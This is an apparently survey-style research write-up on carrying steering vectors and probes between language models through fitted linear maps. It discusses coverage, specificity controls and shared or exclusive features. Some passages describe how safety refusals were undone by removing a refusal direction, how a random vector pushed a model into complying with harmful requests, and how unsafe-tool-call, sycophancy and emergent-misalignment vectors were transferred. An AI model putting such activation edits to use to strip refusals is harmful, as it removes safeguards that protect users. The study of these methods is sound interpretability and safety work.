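| Ordinary questions and a few concept texts | 0.97 | 102% | 0.65 | 43% | 0.77 | 90% |
| Ordinary questions and similar texts from other datasets | 0.96 | 88% | 0.77 | 73% | 0.73 | 82% |
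| Ordinary questions and all the concept texts | 0.995 | 102% | 0.83 | 88% | 0.93 | 98% |

Across 3,500 refusal runs, the rank correlation between $c$ and recovery was 0.67. Average recovery was 4% of the native effect for runs with $c$ below 0.8 and 99% for runs with $c$ of at least 0.95. In the second group, 94% of runs recovered at least 80% of the native effect.

These cut-offs don't carry over to other concepts. The correctness direction recovered 77% on TruthfulQA with a score of 0.64, but 43% on ARC with a score of 0.65. An engineer with a new concept can use $c$ to compare two sets of fitting texts, and a very low value is a good reason to stop. But nobody has shown that 0.95 is enough for honesty or politeness.

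A more serious limitation is that $c$ contains almost no information about the target. It depends on the source's activations and vector and on the penalty, and the target's activations affect only the choice of penalty. Two targets could therefore have nearly the same $c$ even if one does not use the concept at all. When Armstrong and colleagues compared refusal pairs that all used the general map, $c$ had no relation to recovery (a correlation of −0.05).

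One alternative does take the target into account by measuring how well the map predicts the target's activations on the examples that define the vector. This requires running the target on those examples, but it doesn't require labels from the target. Over all the refusal runs, this measure had a correlation of 0.74 with recovery, slightly better than $c$ did.

### Why maps failed across subject domains

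Coverage also explains a result that seemed to count against transfer. Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Thinking in Different Spaces*, fitted maps between 20 pairs of models on 200 questions from either TruthfulQA or GSM8K and tested each map on the other set. The maps fitted on TruthfulQA had an average $R^2$ of 0.34 on new TruthfulQA questions but −3.83 on GSM8K. The maps fitted on GSM8K scored −1.73 on TruthfulQA. A negative $R^2$ means the map predicted worse than always guessing that set's average activation. They concluded that models keep verbal and mathematical reasoning in orthogonal subspaces.

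The later 11-model study repeated the test with nine domains, including law, medicine and programming. Maps fitted on one domain reached an average $R^2$ of 0.48 on new texts from that domain and −1.94 on the other eight. A single map fitted on all nine reached 0.47, nearly matching the single-domain maps on their own domains. Even if the two kinds of reasoning occupy separate subspaces, one linear map can handle both if it is fitted on texts from both. The earlier maps failed because they were extrapolating to a domain they had no data on.

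A map fitted on eight of the nine domains still scored −0.62 on the ninth, so variety alone is not enough. The number of texts also matters, since a map fitted on only 600 texts from all nine domains reached 0.27.

However, a negative $R^2$ does not prove that a steering vector will fail. Suppose a map predicts every difference between maths problems perfectly but shifts every activation by the same two units, and the true activations have a variance of 1 around their average. Then $R^2 = 1 - 4/1 = -3$. Like the map's offset, this constant error drops out of a difference of means, so the map would still transfer the vector perfectly. Coverage of the particular vector, or the fit along it, is therefore the relevant measure, rather than the overall fit. In *Thinking in Different Spaces*, overall fit had almost no correlation (−0.07) with how often a mapped activation corrected the target's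 answer.

### Evidence from other concepts and maps

Other groups have also found that the choice of fitting texts matters. Sadeghi and Becker fitted their maps on Wikipedia text, and the maps explained only 13–47% of the variation in the target on texts about truthfulness and sentiment, much less than on new Wikipedia sentences. They note that errors in the map may therefore account for part of the steering effect their vectors lost when transferred.

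In *Ventriloquist LLMs*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) tested adding a few relevant texts in a different setting. They mapped the final outputs of one text-embedding model into another and measured how accurately the target's existing classifier labelled the mapped outputs. When they fitted a map from an OpenAI model to a Google one on unrelated texts, the classifier labelled 53.5% of encyclopaedia entries correctly. Adding 64 entries to the fitting texts raised this to 89.3%, and adding 128 raised it to 94.1%. On a harder task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, adding 128 relevant texts raised accuracy only from 44.5% to 48.9%, while a classifier using the target's own outputs reached 65%. So relevant texts usually help, but they don't always make the mapped outputs as accurate to classify as the target's own. These experiments also tested only reading a concept, not steering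 with it.

*VERS* (2026) reports successful steering with a transferred vector for a concept other than refusal. The vector makes a reasoning model second-guess itself less often, which shortens its answers. The researchers found it in a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters and transferred it to three larger Qwen3 models through maps fitted on web text and reasoning traces. It shortened answers to a set of maths questions by 30–35%, whereas random vectors sent through the same maps made answers longer. The researchers still had to tune the strength on each target. On hard competition problems, the larger models lost 3 to 6 percentage points of accuracy, a side effect of steering that no coverage score could reveal.

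Results varied much more for Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*. They fitted maps only on harmless tool-use prompts and found that a transferred vector for unsafe tool calls raised the rate of such calls by 4 to 76 percentage points, depending on the pair of models.

### Choosing a source by patching activations

Someone who can't obtain texts about the concept has to use a general map, and then the choice of source model makes a real difference. Coverage does not help with this choice, so Armstrong and colleagues tried a check that runs the target model. They took a general prompt that they had not used to fit the map, mapped the source's activation into the target's space, rescaled it to the length of the target's own activation, and replaced that activation with it. They then ran the rest of the target's computation and compared its next-token probabilities with those from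 an unmodified run.

The measure of the change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For the original probabilities $p$ and the patched ones $q$, it is

$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_w p(w) \log \frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

summed over every token $w$ in the vocabulary. It is zero if the replacement changes nothing. Suppose the target originally gave two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and gave each 0.5 after patching. The divergence would be 0.8 log(1.6) + 0.2 log(0.4), or about 0.19. Armstrong and colleagues averaged this over 100 prompts from each domain.

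Low divergence is weak evidence that a transferred vector will work well. Among the sources for a given target, those with lower divergence tended to give better refusal vectors, with a correlation of −0.46. Always transferring the vector from the source with the lowest divergence raised average recovery from 54% to 67%, while picking the best source in hindsight would have given 80%. Across targets, the relation was weaker and its confidence interval included zero, because some models are affected more by any replacement.

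The check can rank several sources for one target, but it can't show that any of them is good enough. It also uses only general prompts, so a map could do well on it and still lose the refusal direction.

### What high coverage leaves untested

An engineer who measures a coverage score above 0.95 still has reason to validate the vector. For refusal, the vector would probably work. With 16 prompts of each kind added to the map's training data, 97% of the 500 runs recovered at least 80% of the native effect. But the weakest run recovered only 44%, and an engineer who draws prompts once for one pair of models can't tell without validation whether the result is one of the bad ones. Six of the eight weakest runs had Llama-3.2-1B as the target, a model on which even the native vector had a fairly small effect. Using all 256 prompts of each kind raised the weakest result to 67%.

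These figures also depend on each target's labelled native vector, which Armstrong and colleagues used to choose strengths and check layers. An engineer who skips validation would not have that vector as a guide.

Good coverage can make a result worse. In one set of experiments, Armstrong and colleagues tried to stop models refusing by removing the refusal direction from every layer. With Phi-3-mini as the target, vectors transferred through the general map recovered 21–69% of the native effect, but recovery fell to 4–13% after the researchers added harmful and harmless prompts to the fitting texts. This happened because the method rescales all activations to length 1 before fitting, which produces a vector that is nearly useless for this purpose, and the better map reproduced that vector accurately. Removing a vector built from Phi-3-mini's own rescaled activations left 81% of harmful requests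 refused, compared with 13% for one built from the raw activations.

The evidence for steering is also narrower than the number of runs suggests. Armstrong and colleagues changed the models' behaviour with the refusal vector, but they never steered with the correctness direction or the sentiment probe. Refusal may be an unusually favourable case, since developers deliberately train chat models to refuse and a few dozen prompts separate the two classes cleanly.

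Their check for side effects was mostly a check for broken output. They counted a response as degenerate if it had fewer than three words or if fewer than 30% of its words were distinct. On average, at most 0.4% of the responses steered by transferred vectors failed this test. A model that wrote fluently but had become worse at arithmetic or medical advice would have passed. They also detected refusals by looking for phrases such as "I cannot", which doesn't show whether the model declined for a sensible reason or gave the same refusal to every prompt.

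### Carrying a vector or rebuilding it from the same prompts

An engineer could also use the harmful and harmless prompts that improve the map to compute a native vector directly, just by running the target model on them and subtracting one average activation from the other. Armstrong and colleagues compared the two options using the same 16 prompts of each kind. The native vector rebuilt from those prompts recovered 97% of the full native vector's effect (confidence interval 91–101%), and the transferred vector recovered 103% (99–107%). The intervals overlap, so the transferred vector has at most a small advantage.

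Transferring a refusal vector therefore saves no labelling, because improving the map takes the same harmful and harmless prompts as computing the vector in the target model. The transfer is still scientifically interesting because it shows that a direction found in one model has nearly the same effect as the corresponding direction in another.

Transferring a direction that reads a concept can reduce the number of labels needed. A sentiment probe transferred using 10 unlabelled reviews was 9 percentage points more accurate than one built in the target model from 10 labelled reviews. On ARC, a correctness direction transferred using candidate answers from 200 unlabelled questions did about as well as one built in the target from 25 labelled questions. With all 200 questions labelled, the target's own direction was clearly better, at 109% recovery compared with 88%. Nobody in this study tested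 whether transferring also saves labels when steering towards correct answers.

For a concept like refusal, it makes sense to build the native vector as soon as the engineer has the prompts for improving coverage. This takes only one extra subtraction, because fitting the map already requires the target's activations on those prompts. The native vector gives the engineer an alternative to the transferred vector and a baseline for comparison when both are tested on the target's behaviour.

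## Checking that the two models use the concept in the same way

A map can only send a vector to something that exists in the target model. If the two models correspond only partly, the transferred vector may have a weaker effect than it had in the source model, or a different one. This can happen even when the texts used to fit the map give full coverage, so adding more texts will not fix it.

### Forms of partial correspondence

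The target model may lack the concept. Suppose the source model was trained on a lot of chess commentary and has a direction for "this move is a blunder", while the target was trained on hardly any chess. The target has no matching direction, so the map might send the vector to something loosely related, such as bad news in general.

The target model may split the concept into several directions. For example, the source model may have one direction for politeness, while the target has one for courteous wording and another for deferring to the user's opinions. A transferred politeness vector could align mostly with the deference direction, so an engineer who wanted more "please" and "thank you" would get a model that agrees with users more often.

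The target model may represent two concepts along the same direction. If it does this with hedging and brevity, a transferred vector for hedging will also shorten the answers. The target's native vector would do the same, so a recovery of 100% would not rule this out.

Finally, the target model may represent the concept without acting on it. For example, its activations might encode that the user is probably a child, based on the user's spelling, while no later layer uses this information to choose simpler words. A probe for "child user" would then work well, but adding the same direction would not make the model's wording simpler.

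In real models, some directions seem to mix a concept with other computation, and some seem to encode a concept without affecting the output. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) examined a direction that marks one kind of failure on medical questions. About 88% of the signal in that direction overlapped with computation the model needed to answer at all, and erasing the concept lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. The probe's confidence on a question did not correlate with whether steering helped on that question (r = −0.002). *Representation Without Control* (2026) makes the general point that a variable can be easy to read from activations without having any causal effect on the output.

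### Why a good average fit can hide all four

The usual measure of a map's fit, $R^2$, is an average weighted by variance. Choose axes at right angles in the target's space, and let $p_i$ be the share of the total variance that lies along axis $i$. Then

$$R^2 = \sum_i p_i R_i^2$$

where $R_i^2$ is the fit along that axis alone. Suppose the concept lies along an axis with 0.5% of the variance, and the map reaches 0.70 on every other axis. If it also reaches 0.70 on the concept's axis, the total is 0.70. If it predicts nothing there, the total is 0.6965, and an engineer would never notice the difference.

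This explains how a map can lose a concept that is missing or split in the target without anyone noticing. A merged concept is even harder to detect, because a linear map can predict the target's single direction perfectly from the source's two. $R^2$ also doesn't measure what happens in the layers after the one being mapped, so it could be 1 even if the target represents the concept but doesn't use it.

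Directions with little variance can also strongly affect the output. In steering tests in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026), the eight directions with the most variance changed the output probabilities by an average Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.12 nats. Random directions changed them about five times as much, and the eight directions chosen for their influence on the output changed them by 6.0 nats. A regression that minimises squared error mainly fits the high-variance directions, which had the least influence on the output in these tests.

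### How a map can change what a direction means

A regression can link source and target activations that occur together in the fitting texts even if they represent different concepts. Suppose the source has one axis for sarcasm and another for negativity, while the target has an axis for negativity but none for sarcasm. Suppose also that every fitting text is as negative as it is sarcastic, so the source's two entries are always equal. Any two weights that add up to 1 then predict the target's negativity perfectly. The ridge penalty favours the weights with the smallest sum of squares, which are ½ and ½. The map therefore turns a pure sarcasm vector, (1, 0), into a negativity vector of length ½, and rescaling it to the standard length makes it an ordinary negativity vector.

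Adding sarcastic praise and sincere complaints to the fitting texts would separate the two entries. The weight on sarcasm would then fall almost to zero, which is correct because the target has nothing that matches sarcasm. But rescaling would still enlarge any remaining estimation error and apply it at full strength. The carried vector's length before rescaling is therefore worth recording. If coverage is high and the vector is still much shorter than those for other concepts, the target may lack the concept.

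A map can also make two models look more alike than they are. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) studied networks made by joining the first part of one model to the last part of another through a fitted layer. These networks could work well even when the two original models relied on different cues, because the fitted layer translated between them. In some cases the layer relied on cues that neither model had used.

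Two models can attach different associations to a concept even when no map is involved. *From Stories to Features* (2026) built vectors for the same concepts separately in Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and listed the 20 words that each vector promoted most. The overlap between two models' lists averaged 0.028, or about one shared word, compared with 0.001 for unrelated concepts. The shared words were mainly the concept's own name and its variants, and the rest included word fragments and words in other languages. The low overlap probably exaggerates the disagreement, because reading a middle-layer vector directly through the output embeddings is a crude way to find out what it does.

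Training data can cause such differences. *Double Trouble* (2026) compared models trained on English and a second language. The position of the same English concept relative to its neighbours depended on the second language, even when the amount of English was equal. Aligning two models on common English words therefore did not show that other concepts had the same relationships in both.

### Reading a concept transfers better than steering it

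Sadeghi and Becker, of Fraunhofer IAIS in Germany, made the most direct comparison of the two uses of a direction, probing and steering. In November 2026 they transferred probes and steering vectors between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, in all six ordered pairs, at a layer a little before the middle of each model. They fitted the maps on neutral text and used the reverse map to transfer the probes. The concepts were truthfulness, sentiment and "unknown", meaning that none of a model's six answers to a trivia question was correct.

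They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it. Guessing scores 0.5, so they counted only the score above 0.5. If the target model's own probe scored 0.96 and a transferred probe scored 0.90, the transferred probe would keep 0.40/0.46, or 87%, of the target probe's score above guessing.

For steering, they compared vectors carried over from the other model with the target model's own, at strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally. They measured the effect on truthfulness as the rise in the likelihood of the true answer relative to the most likely false one. For sentiment, they measured the rise in positive words relative to negative ones after "Overall, the experience was". For "unknown", they counted how many more questions the model declined to answer, among those it had previously answered wrongly and inconsistently.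 The table gives each carried direction's performance as a percentage of that of the target's own direction.

| Source → target | Truthfulness: reading | Steering | Sentiment: reading | Steering | "Unknown": reading | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Qwen | 81 | 64 | 89 | 93 | 92 | 40 |
| Llama → Gemma | 89 | 44 | 86 | 72 | 92 | 57 |
| Qwen → Llama | 83 | 54 | 91 | 65 | 89 | 30 |
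| Qwen → Gemma | 88 | 53 | 91 | 70 | 91 | 40 |
| Gemma → Llama | 91 | 62 | 91 | 70 | 95 | 32 |
| Gemma → Qwen | 89 | 69 | 91 | 81 | 96 | 79 |

For truthfulness and sentiment, transferred probes kept 81–91% of the native probe's above-chance performance, and transferred vectors kept 44–93% of the native steering effect. Reading transferred better than steering in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The gap was widest for "unknown", where transferred vectors kept only 30–79% of the steering effect. That concept may also be a harder case because its labels depend on which questions each model can answer. Agreement between the three models on this was only moderate (Cohen's kappa of 0.56 to 0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so a vector built from Llama's failures is based on a somewhat different set of questions than one built from Qwen's failures.

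The scoring makes the gap look larger than it is. The native probes scored close to the maximum, where a probe can lose a third of its separation between the two classes and still keep about 85% of its above-chance score. When Sadeghi and Becker measured the separation itself, carried probes kept 65–79% of it for truthfulness and sentiment, and reading came out ahead in 9 of the 12 comparisons.

Before running the tests, the researchers decided to call a role strongly shared at 80% or more and weakly shared below 50%. By these rules, nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive. Two, both for sentiment vectors carried into Qwen, showed that reading and steering were both shared. Only the truthfulness vector carried from Llama to Gemma clearly combined shared reading with weak steering. The comparisons involve just three models, so they are far from 12 independent results.

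Part of the loss in steering may come from the maps, whose $R^2$ fell from 0.48–0.70 on neutral text to 0.13–0.47 on the concept texts. Sadeghi and Becker did not repeat the comparison with maps that were also fitted on concept texts. However, poor fit does not explain which pairs did worst. For truthfulness, the two maps into Gemma had the best fit on both kinds of text, but the vectors transferred through them recovered the least steering.

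A plausible reason that reading is easier than steering is that a transferred probe works if the target's activations contain anything that correlates with the concept, whether or not the model uses it. A steering vector has to push along a direction that the later layers respond to. Even within a single model, a direction can be good for one purpose and poor for the other. The best probe for truthfulness steered only 21–64% as strongly as the difference of means did in the same model. In Gemma, the difference of means steered even though it was a poor probe for truthfulness, with a score of 0.60.

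If a truthfulness probe transferred from another model separates true statements from false ones in the new model, then the new model represents something related to truth. This doesn't show that adding a transferred vector will make the new model more truthful.

### Vectors that point away from the native one and still steer

Checking a transferred vector by its cosine with the native one can reject vectors that work. The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. When Sadeghi and Becker transferred sentiment vectors into Gemma, the cosines were −0.17 and −0.02, no better than for vectors built from shuffled labels. The transferred vectors still had 72% and 70% of the native effect.

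Gemma's native vector seems to have most of its length along directions that have little to do with sentiment. As an invented example, suppose the native vector is (1, 5), the carried one is (1, −0.5), and the behaviour depends only on the first entry. Their cosine is −0.26, yet both push the behaviour the same way. This explanation fits another of Sadeghi and Becker's measurements. When they adjusted the source's and Gemma's directions to give less weight to axes with a lot of irrelevant variation, the cosine rose to as much as 0.50 with Llama as the source and 0.64 with Qwen.

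The "unknown" vector transferred from Qwen to Gemma had a cosine of −0.36, but it still made Gemma decline 7 percentage points more of its uncertain errors. A random direction raised the rate by 1 point, and the native vector raised it by 18. Sadeghi and Becker did not test the transferred vector with its sign reversed, which would have been a stronger check that its direction mattered.

*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) reports a similar result in models that process both images and text. In the four pairings that involved Ministral-3, emotion vectors built from text had cosines of only 0.18–0.29 with the target model's own vectors after mapping. They still steered selectively, both when added and when subtracted. A low cosine is therefore a reason to test the vector's behaviour rather than discard the vector.

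### Features found in only one model

Jiralerspong and Bricken (February 2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, looked directly for things that one model represents and another does not. A crosscoder breaks the activations of two models into a single list of features, each of which normally has a direction in both models. Standard crosscoders tend to find shared features, because these help to reconstruct both models' activations. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved part of the list for each model, and trained this crosscoder on 100 million pairs of middle-layer activations from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B.

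The features reserved for Qwen included one for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and Llama's included one for American exceptionalism. To check that these were really exclusive, the study fitted an ordinary linear map between the models and used it to carry each feature across. It then steered both models and had another language model rate how similar the effects were, from 1 to 5. Both features received the lowest rating. Over 30 prompts, each had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other.

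The same method compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model and found a feature in GPT-OSS that controls refusals on copyright grounds, a reason for which the DeepSeek model does not refuse. At high strength, the feature made GPT-OSS refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. The general refusal vector that Armstrong and colleagues studied transferred almost perfectly once the map covered it, but this does not guarantee that a vector for a particular reason for refusing will also transfer.

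"Exclusive" here describes a representation, not knowledge. Jiralerspong and Bricken stress that Llama may well have learned what the Communist Party's positions are, even though it has no direction that corresponds linearly to Qwen's. Their check also depends on the linear map, so a feature could look exclusive because the texts used to fit the map hardly varied along it. Most of the features they flagged as exclusive did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour.

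The way a crosscoder is trained can also make a shared concept look exclusive to one model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) re-examined features that seemed to exist in a chat model but not in its base model. Many were artefacts of the training loss, which had either shrunk the base model's version of the feature to zero even though it was useful, or split one concept into two features. An engineer should therefore treat an "exclusive" label as a reason to run a steering test.

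Jiralerspong and Bricken's other experiment is more encouraging for transfer. They took vectors for evil, hallucinating and sycophantic behaviour in Llama and looked for matches among the crosscoder's 131,072 features. No feature matched closely, with highest cosines of 0.35, 0.26 and 0.38. They rebuilt each vector in Qwen as a weighted average of the shared features most similar to it. With the rebuilt sycophancy vector, Qwen flattered its user much as Llama had with the original. So a concept spread over several features can still transfer if the target model has counterparts for enough of them.

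### Transferring whole activations

Other researchers have tried to transfer a model's entire internal state instead of a single direction. This is harder than steering, but it shows that a good match between activations can still fall far short of producing a useful effect.

*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, first released August 2026) trained small nonlinear networks to map middle-layer activations from one model to another. It then tested whether a mapped activation was closer to the target model's real activation for the same question than to its activations for 19 other questions. For three pairs of ordinary text-generating models, it was closer 45–50% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. When the target was FLAN-T5, which reads text in both directions, the rate was 5%.

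He then inserted the mapped activation into the target model while it answered a blank prompt, and checked whether the resulting text was closest to the original question. From Qwen2-0.5B to Phi-3-mini, this worked in 7 of 30 trials (23.3%), and never when he inserted the activation for a wrong question. With Mistral-7B as the target, it failed in every trial from both source models, even though the mapped activations had matched Mistral's own activations just as well.

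The one success is modest, with a 95% confidence interval from 10% to 40%, and the text was usually related to the question without answering it. For example, inserting the state for "What is the square of 9?" led Phi-3-mini to write about the area of a triangle. The failures with Mistral are hard to interpret because Cárdenas Piepereit used a single layer and a compressed version of the model. Either could have caused the failures, so they do not prove that Mistral uses these representations differently.

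Zhang and Xin (2026) found a much closer match in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*. They mapped activations from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M, two models from one family that split text into the same tokens. After normalising the activations to the same length, they measured an average cosine of 0.97 between mapped and real activations and an $R^2$ of 0.88. They then tested whether the mapped activations helped the larger model answer 396 questions that require combining several facts.

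| What went into the larger model | Correct answer in the output |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.8% |
| Its own activations, reinserted | 8.8% |
| A small addition of mapped activations | 9.3% |
| Mapped activations in place of its own | 0.3% |
| The same, rescaled to the normal length | 0.8% |
| Mapped activations from the wrong questions | 0.6% |
| Random vectors of the normal length | 0.0% |

The small addition raised accuracy by 0.42 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 1.26. This result is weak evidence about steering, because the addition barely changed the larger model's activations. That model had also already read the same question, so there may have been nothing useful to add. Even a written message from the smaller model did not help (8.3%).

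Replacing the activations is a more informative test. Reinserting the model's own activations did no harm, so the procedure itself was sound. Rescaling corrected a large mismatch in length (about 0.85 against 69) but barely improved the result. The remaining error in the mapped activations looked small by cosine and $R^2$, but it was enough to destroy the answers. Steering is less demanding because it adds to the target model's activation instead of replacing it, but a cosine of 0.97 averaged over whole activations is no evidence that the map preserves any particular steering vector.

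### Concept vectors that agree up to a rotation

The best evidence that models share more than readable traces of a concept comes from Murphy and Brostow, who define word vectors by their effect on the output. After a single rotation into the target model's space, the vectors' side effects at middle depth still correlated at 0.78 with those of the target's own vectors.

They also tested whether models arrange these vectors in the same way before any map is applied. For 1,456 words and 207 pairs of models from different families, they measured the angles between words within each model and compared them across the pair. On a scale where unrelated arrangements score 0 and identical ones score 1, similarity rose from 0.50 at the first layer to 0.78 in late layers. Shuffling the words reduced it to 0.002. This high similarity explains why one rotation works well, though not perfectly.

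The agreement can also extend from text to images. Murphy and Brostow took the difference between "elephant" and "dog" from a language model and transferred it to Qwen3-VL-2B, a model that answers questions about images. They added it to one half of an image that showed two dogs. In tests of this kind, Qwen3-VL-2B reported the new object in only that half 92% of the time, compared with 100% when the vector came from Qwen3-VL-2B itself. This is strong evidence that the two models use the concept in the same way, because the transferred vector usually changed what the model reported only where it was added.

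In the same work, image models trained without labels had activations that aligned with those of language models, but their directions did not have corresponding effects on the output. The models scored 0.140 on a measure of shared nearest neighbours, below the 0.174 of versions with randomised layers. These models have no output that names objects, so Murphy and Brostow had to attach one, which may explain some of the difference.

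The same word's vector can have different side effects in different language models. When each model received its own vector for a word, the side effects correlated across models at only about 0.45. A transferred vector's side effects were much more similar to those of the target's own vector than the side effects of two models' own vectors were to each other. An engineer who has measured a vector's side effects in the source model should not expect the same ones in the target.

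A carried vector can also lose precision. When Murphy and Brostow steered image classifiers with vectors from language models, closely related classes rose about two thirds as much as the intended class. A vector for one breed of dog would mostly push towards dogs in general. The intended class rose more than all its close relatives in 47% of tests, compared with 29% by chance. If a test recorded only whether the intended class rose, nearly all of these would count as successes, so the prompts and answers used to check a carried vector should include closely related concepts.

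## Testing whether the direction itself causes the effect

A transferred vector can produce the wanted change even when its specific direction isn't the cause. Adding a large enough vector in almost any direction disrupts a model, often enough to stop its earlier behaviour. To find out whether the direction matters, an engineer repeats the test with other vectors of the same size, called specificity controls, and checks whether they change the behaviour as much.

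### Why a large push can look like success

Random steering vectors are better at stopping a behaviour than at starting one. A vector can stop a model from writing code by making it write something else, but to make a model refuse a harmless request, it has to produce particular words, which rarely happens by chance. Armstrong and colleagues sent random vectors through their general map and applied them to ten models at strengths of up to 1.2 times the typical activation length. The models refused 2–4% of harmless requests at every strength, compared with 2% without steering.

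A rough calculation for the last layer shows how large such a push has to be. Suppose a model is about to start its answer with a code marker, whose score beats the next-best token's by $g$. A push $r$ changes the gap by $r \cdot (w_1 - w_2)$, where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the two tokens' output embeddings. The most efficient push closes the gap with a length of $g / \|w_1 - w_2\|$. A random push of length $L$ typically changes the gap by only

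$$\frac{L \, \|w_1 - w_2\|}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in the activation. With 2,500 entries, it would therefore have to be about 50 times as long as the most efficient one. In practice a shorter random push will do, because any of the thousands of other tokens can overtake the code marker.

Steering a model with a random vector can change its behavior even when its text stays fluent. Small random vectors are mostly harmless. In *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2024), the coherence of a model's text stayed flat at first as random vectors grew, then fell gradually. But in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) found a model in which a random vector raised the rate of compliance with harmful requests from 47.5% to 82.5%, while 97.5% of the answers still passed a coherence check.

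### What each control rules out

| Control | How to build it | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Draw every entry at random | Any push of this size would work |
| Orthogonal | Draw a random vector and subtract the part that lies along the real one | The random vector happened to overlap with the real one |
| Wrong layer | Take the vector for the same concept from another layer | Any vector built from these examples would work |
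| Wrong source | Carry a vector from a model other than the intended source | Any carried vector would work |
| Mapped random | Send a random source vector through the same map | The map turns any input into an effective vector |
| Mismatched pairs | Refit the map after shuffling which target activation goes with which text | The map works without a real correspondence between the models |
| Reversed sign | Multiply the real vector by −1 | The effect comes from disturbance, whichever way the vector points |

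Random and orthogonal controls are almost the same in a high-dimensional space. The cosine between a random vector with $d$ entries and any fixed direction is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.016 when $d$ is 4,096, so subtracting the overlap changes the vector very little. The subtraction matters much more for a mapped random vector, because the map can add overlap that the source vector did not have.

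Wrong-layer and wrong-source controls are informative when they have no effect, but hard to interpret when they also produce the steering effect, because they may contain the same concept. Neighbouring layers share most of the residual stream, so a vector from the wrong layer may still be roughly right. Likewise, if several models share a concept, a vector from the wrong source should work.

### Making the controls the same size

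The usual method is to rescale every control to the real vector's length. But two vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, therefore match vectors by the Kullback–Leibler divergence they cause on neutral prompts. For a small push of strength $c$ along a direction $v$ of length 1, this is approximately

$$\text{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2} c^2 \, v^\top F v$$

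where the matrix $F$ describes how sensitive the model's output probabilities are to pushes in each direction. If the output is four times as sensitive along the real vector as along a random one, the random vector has to be twice as long to cause the same disturbance. At equal length it would be a weaker dose, and the real vector would look more specific than it is.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) tested native vectors for seven behaviours in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The native vectors had much larger effects than both random vectors of equal length and controls that caused equal disturbance. A transferred vector that doesn't outperform these controls is therefore doing worse than a typical native one.

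### How many controls to run

Comparing a steering vector with one random vector is not enough to show that its direction causes the effect. Luo and colleagues steered Qwen3-14B against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, using a native vector and 320 random vectors that disturbed the model equally. The random vectors had on average 26.5% of the native vector's effect. Random vectors have no preferred sign, so an average this far above zero means that disturbing the model at all raised the score. One in 20 random vectors had more than 55% of the native vector's effect, but none matched it.

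If $k$ out of $B$ random vectors do at least as well as the real one, the usual estimate of the probability of such a result by chance is

$$p = \frac{k + 1}{B + 1}$$

With a single random vector, $p$ can't be lower than 0.5, however badly that vector performs. An engineer needs at least 19 random vectors to reach 0.05.

Luo and colleagues also tried a stricter control, which shuffles the labels behind the vector. The real vector is an average of many differences between paired examples, and the control flips the sign of each difference at random before averaging. If most of the differences point roughly the same way, the shuffled average is short but still lies close to the original line, and rescaling restores its length. A quarter of the shuffled vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the real one. Four of the 320 outperformed the real one, but all four were nearly the same vector, with cosines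 above 0.80, so their success is poor evidence that the direction does not matter.

A transferred vector could also beat every random control vector even if the map had turned it far from the native direction. In this experiment, vectors with a cosine of about 0.3 to the real one had 73% of its effect.

Passing also doesn't show that the vector acts through the intended concept. Luo and colleagues took 64 facts and wrote two prompts for each, one in which the user was wrong and one in which the user was right. They scored two models in two ways each. In all four cases the vector raised the correct answer's score when the user was wrong, but in three of them it also lowered that score when the user was right. In those three cases the vector seems to have made the model contradict the user whether the user was right or wrong.

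### Carried vectors that did no better than random ones

The main evidence against transferred vectors comes from Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*. Syed fine-tuned four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters (Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Gemma-2-2B and Ministral-3-3B) on about 6,000 examples of insecure code. Such training can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model also starts to behave badly on subjects unrelated to code. Syed measured one symptom by counting how many answers to 115 prompts contained unsolicited code or references to insecure code. The count rose from 4 in each original model to between 43 and 76 after fine-tuning.

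To build each native vector, Syed subtracted the original model's average activation from the further-trained model's, using the last layer and the last token of each prompt. Subtracting this vector from the activations while the model ran reduced the number of answers with code by 38 in Qwen, 51 in Llama, 38 in Ministral and 21 in Gemma. Syed counted a control as passed if it produced less than half of the native vector's reduction. The native vectors in Qwen, Llama and Ministral passed the random, orthogonal and wrong-layer controls, and the random and orthogonal vectors changed at most 2 answers in these three models. Gemma's vector failed the random control with one random draw and passed it with three others.

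Syed then used a ridge map to transfer the vectors between all 12 ordered pairs of models. Six transferred vectors reduced the count by at least 13, and the other six changed it by 0 or 1. The table shows the six that worked. The recovery column gives the transferred vector's reduction divided by the native vector's reduction in the same target model.

| Source → target | Answers with code before | After | Recovery | Random | Orthogonal | Wrong layer or source |
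|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma → Qwen | 70 | 27 | 113% | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Qwen → Llama | 79 | 33 | 90% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Gemma → Llama | 79 | 56 | 45% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
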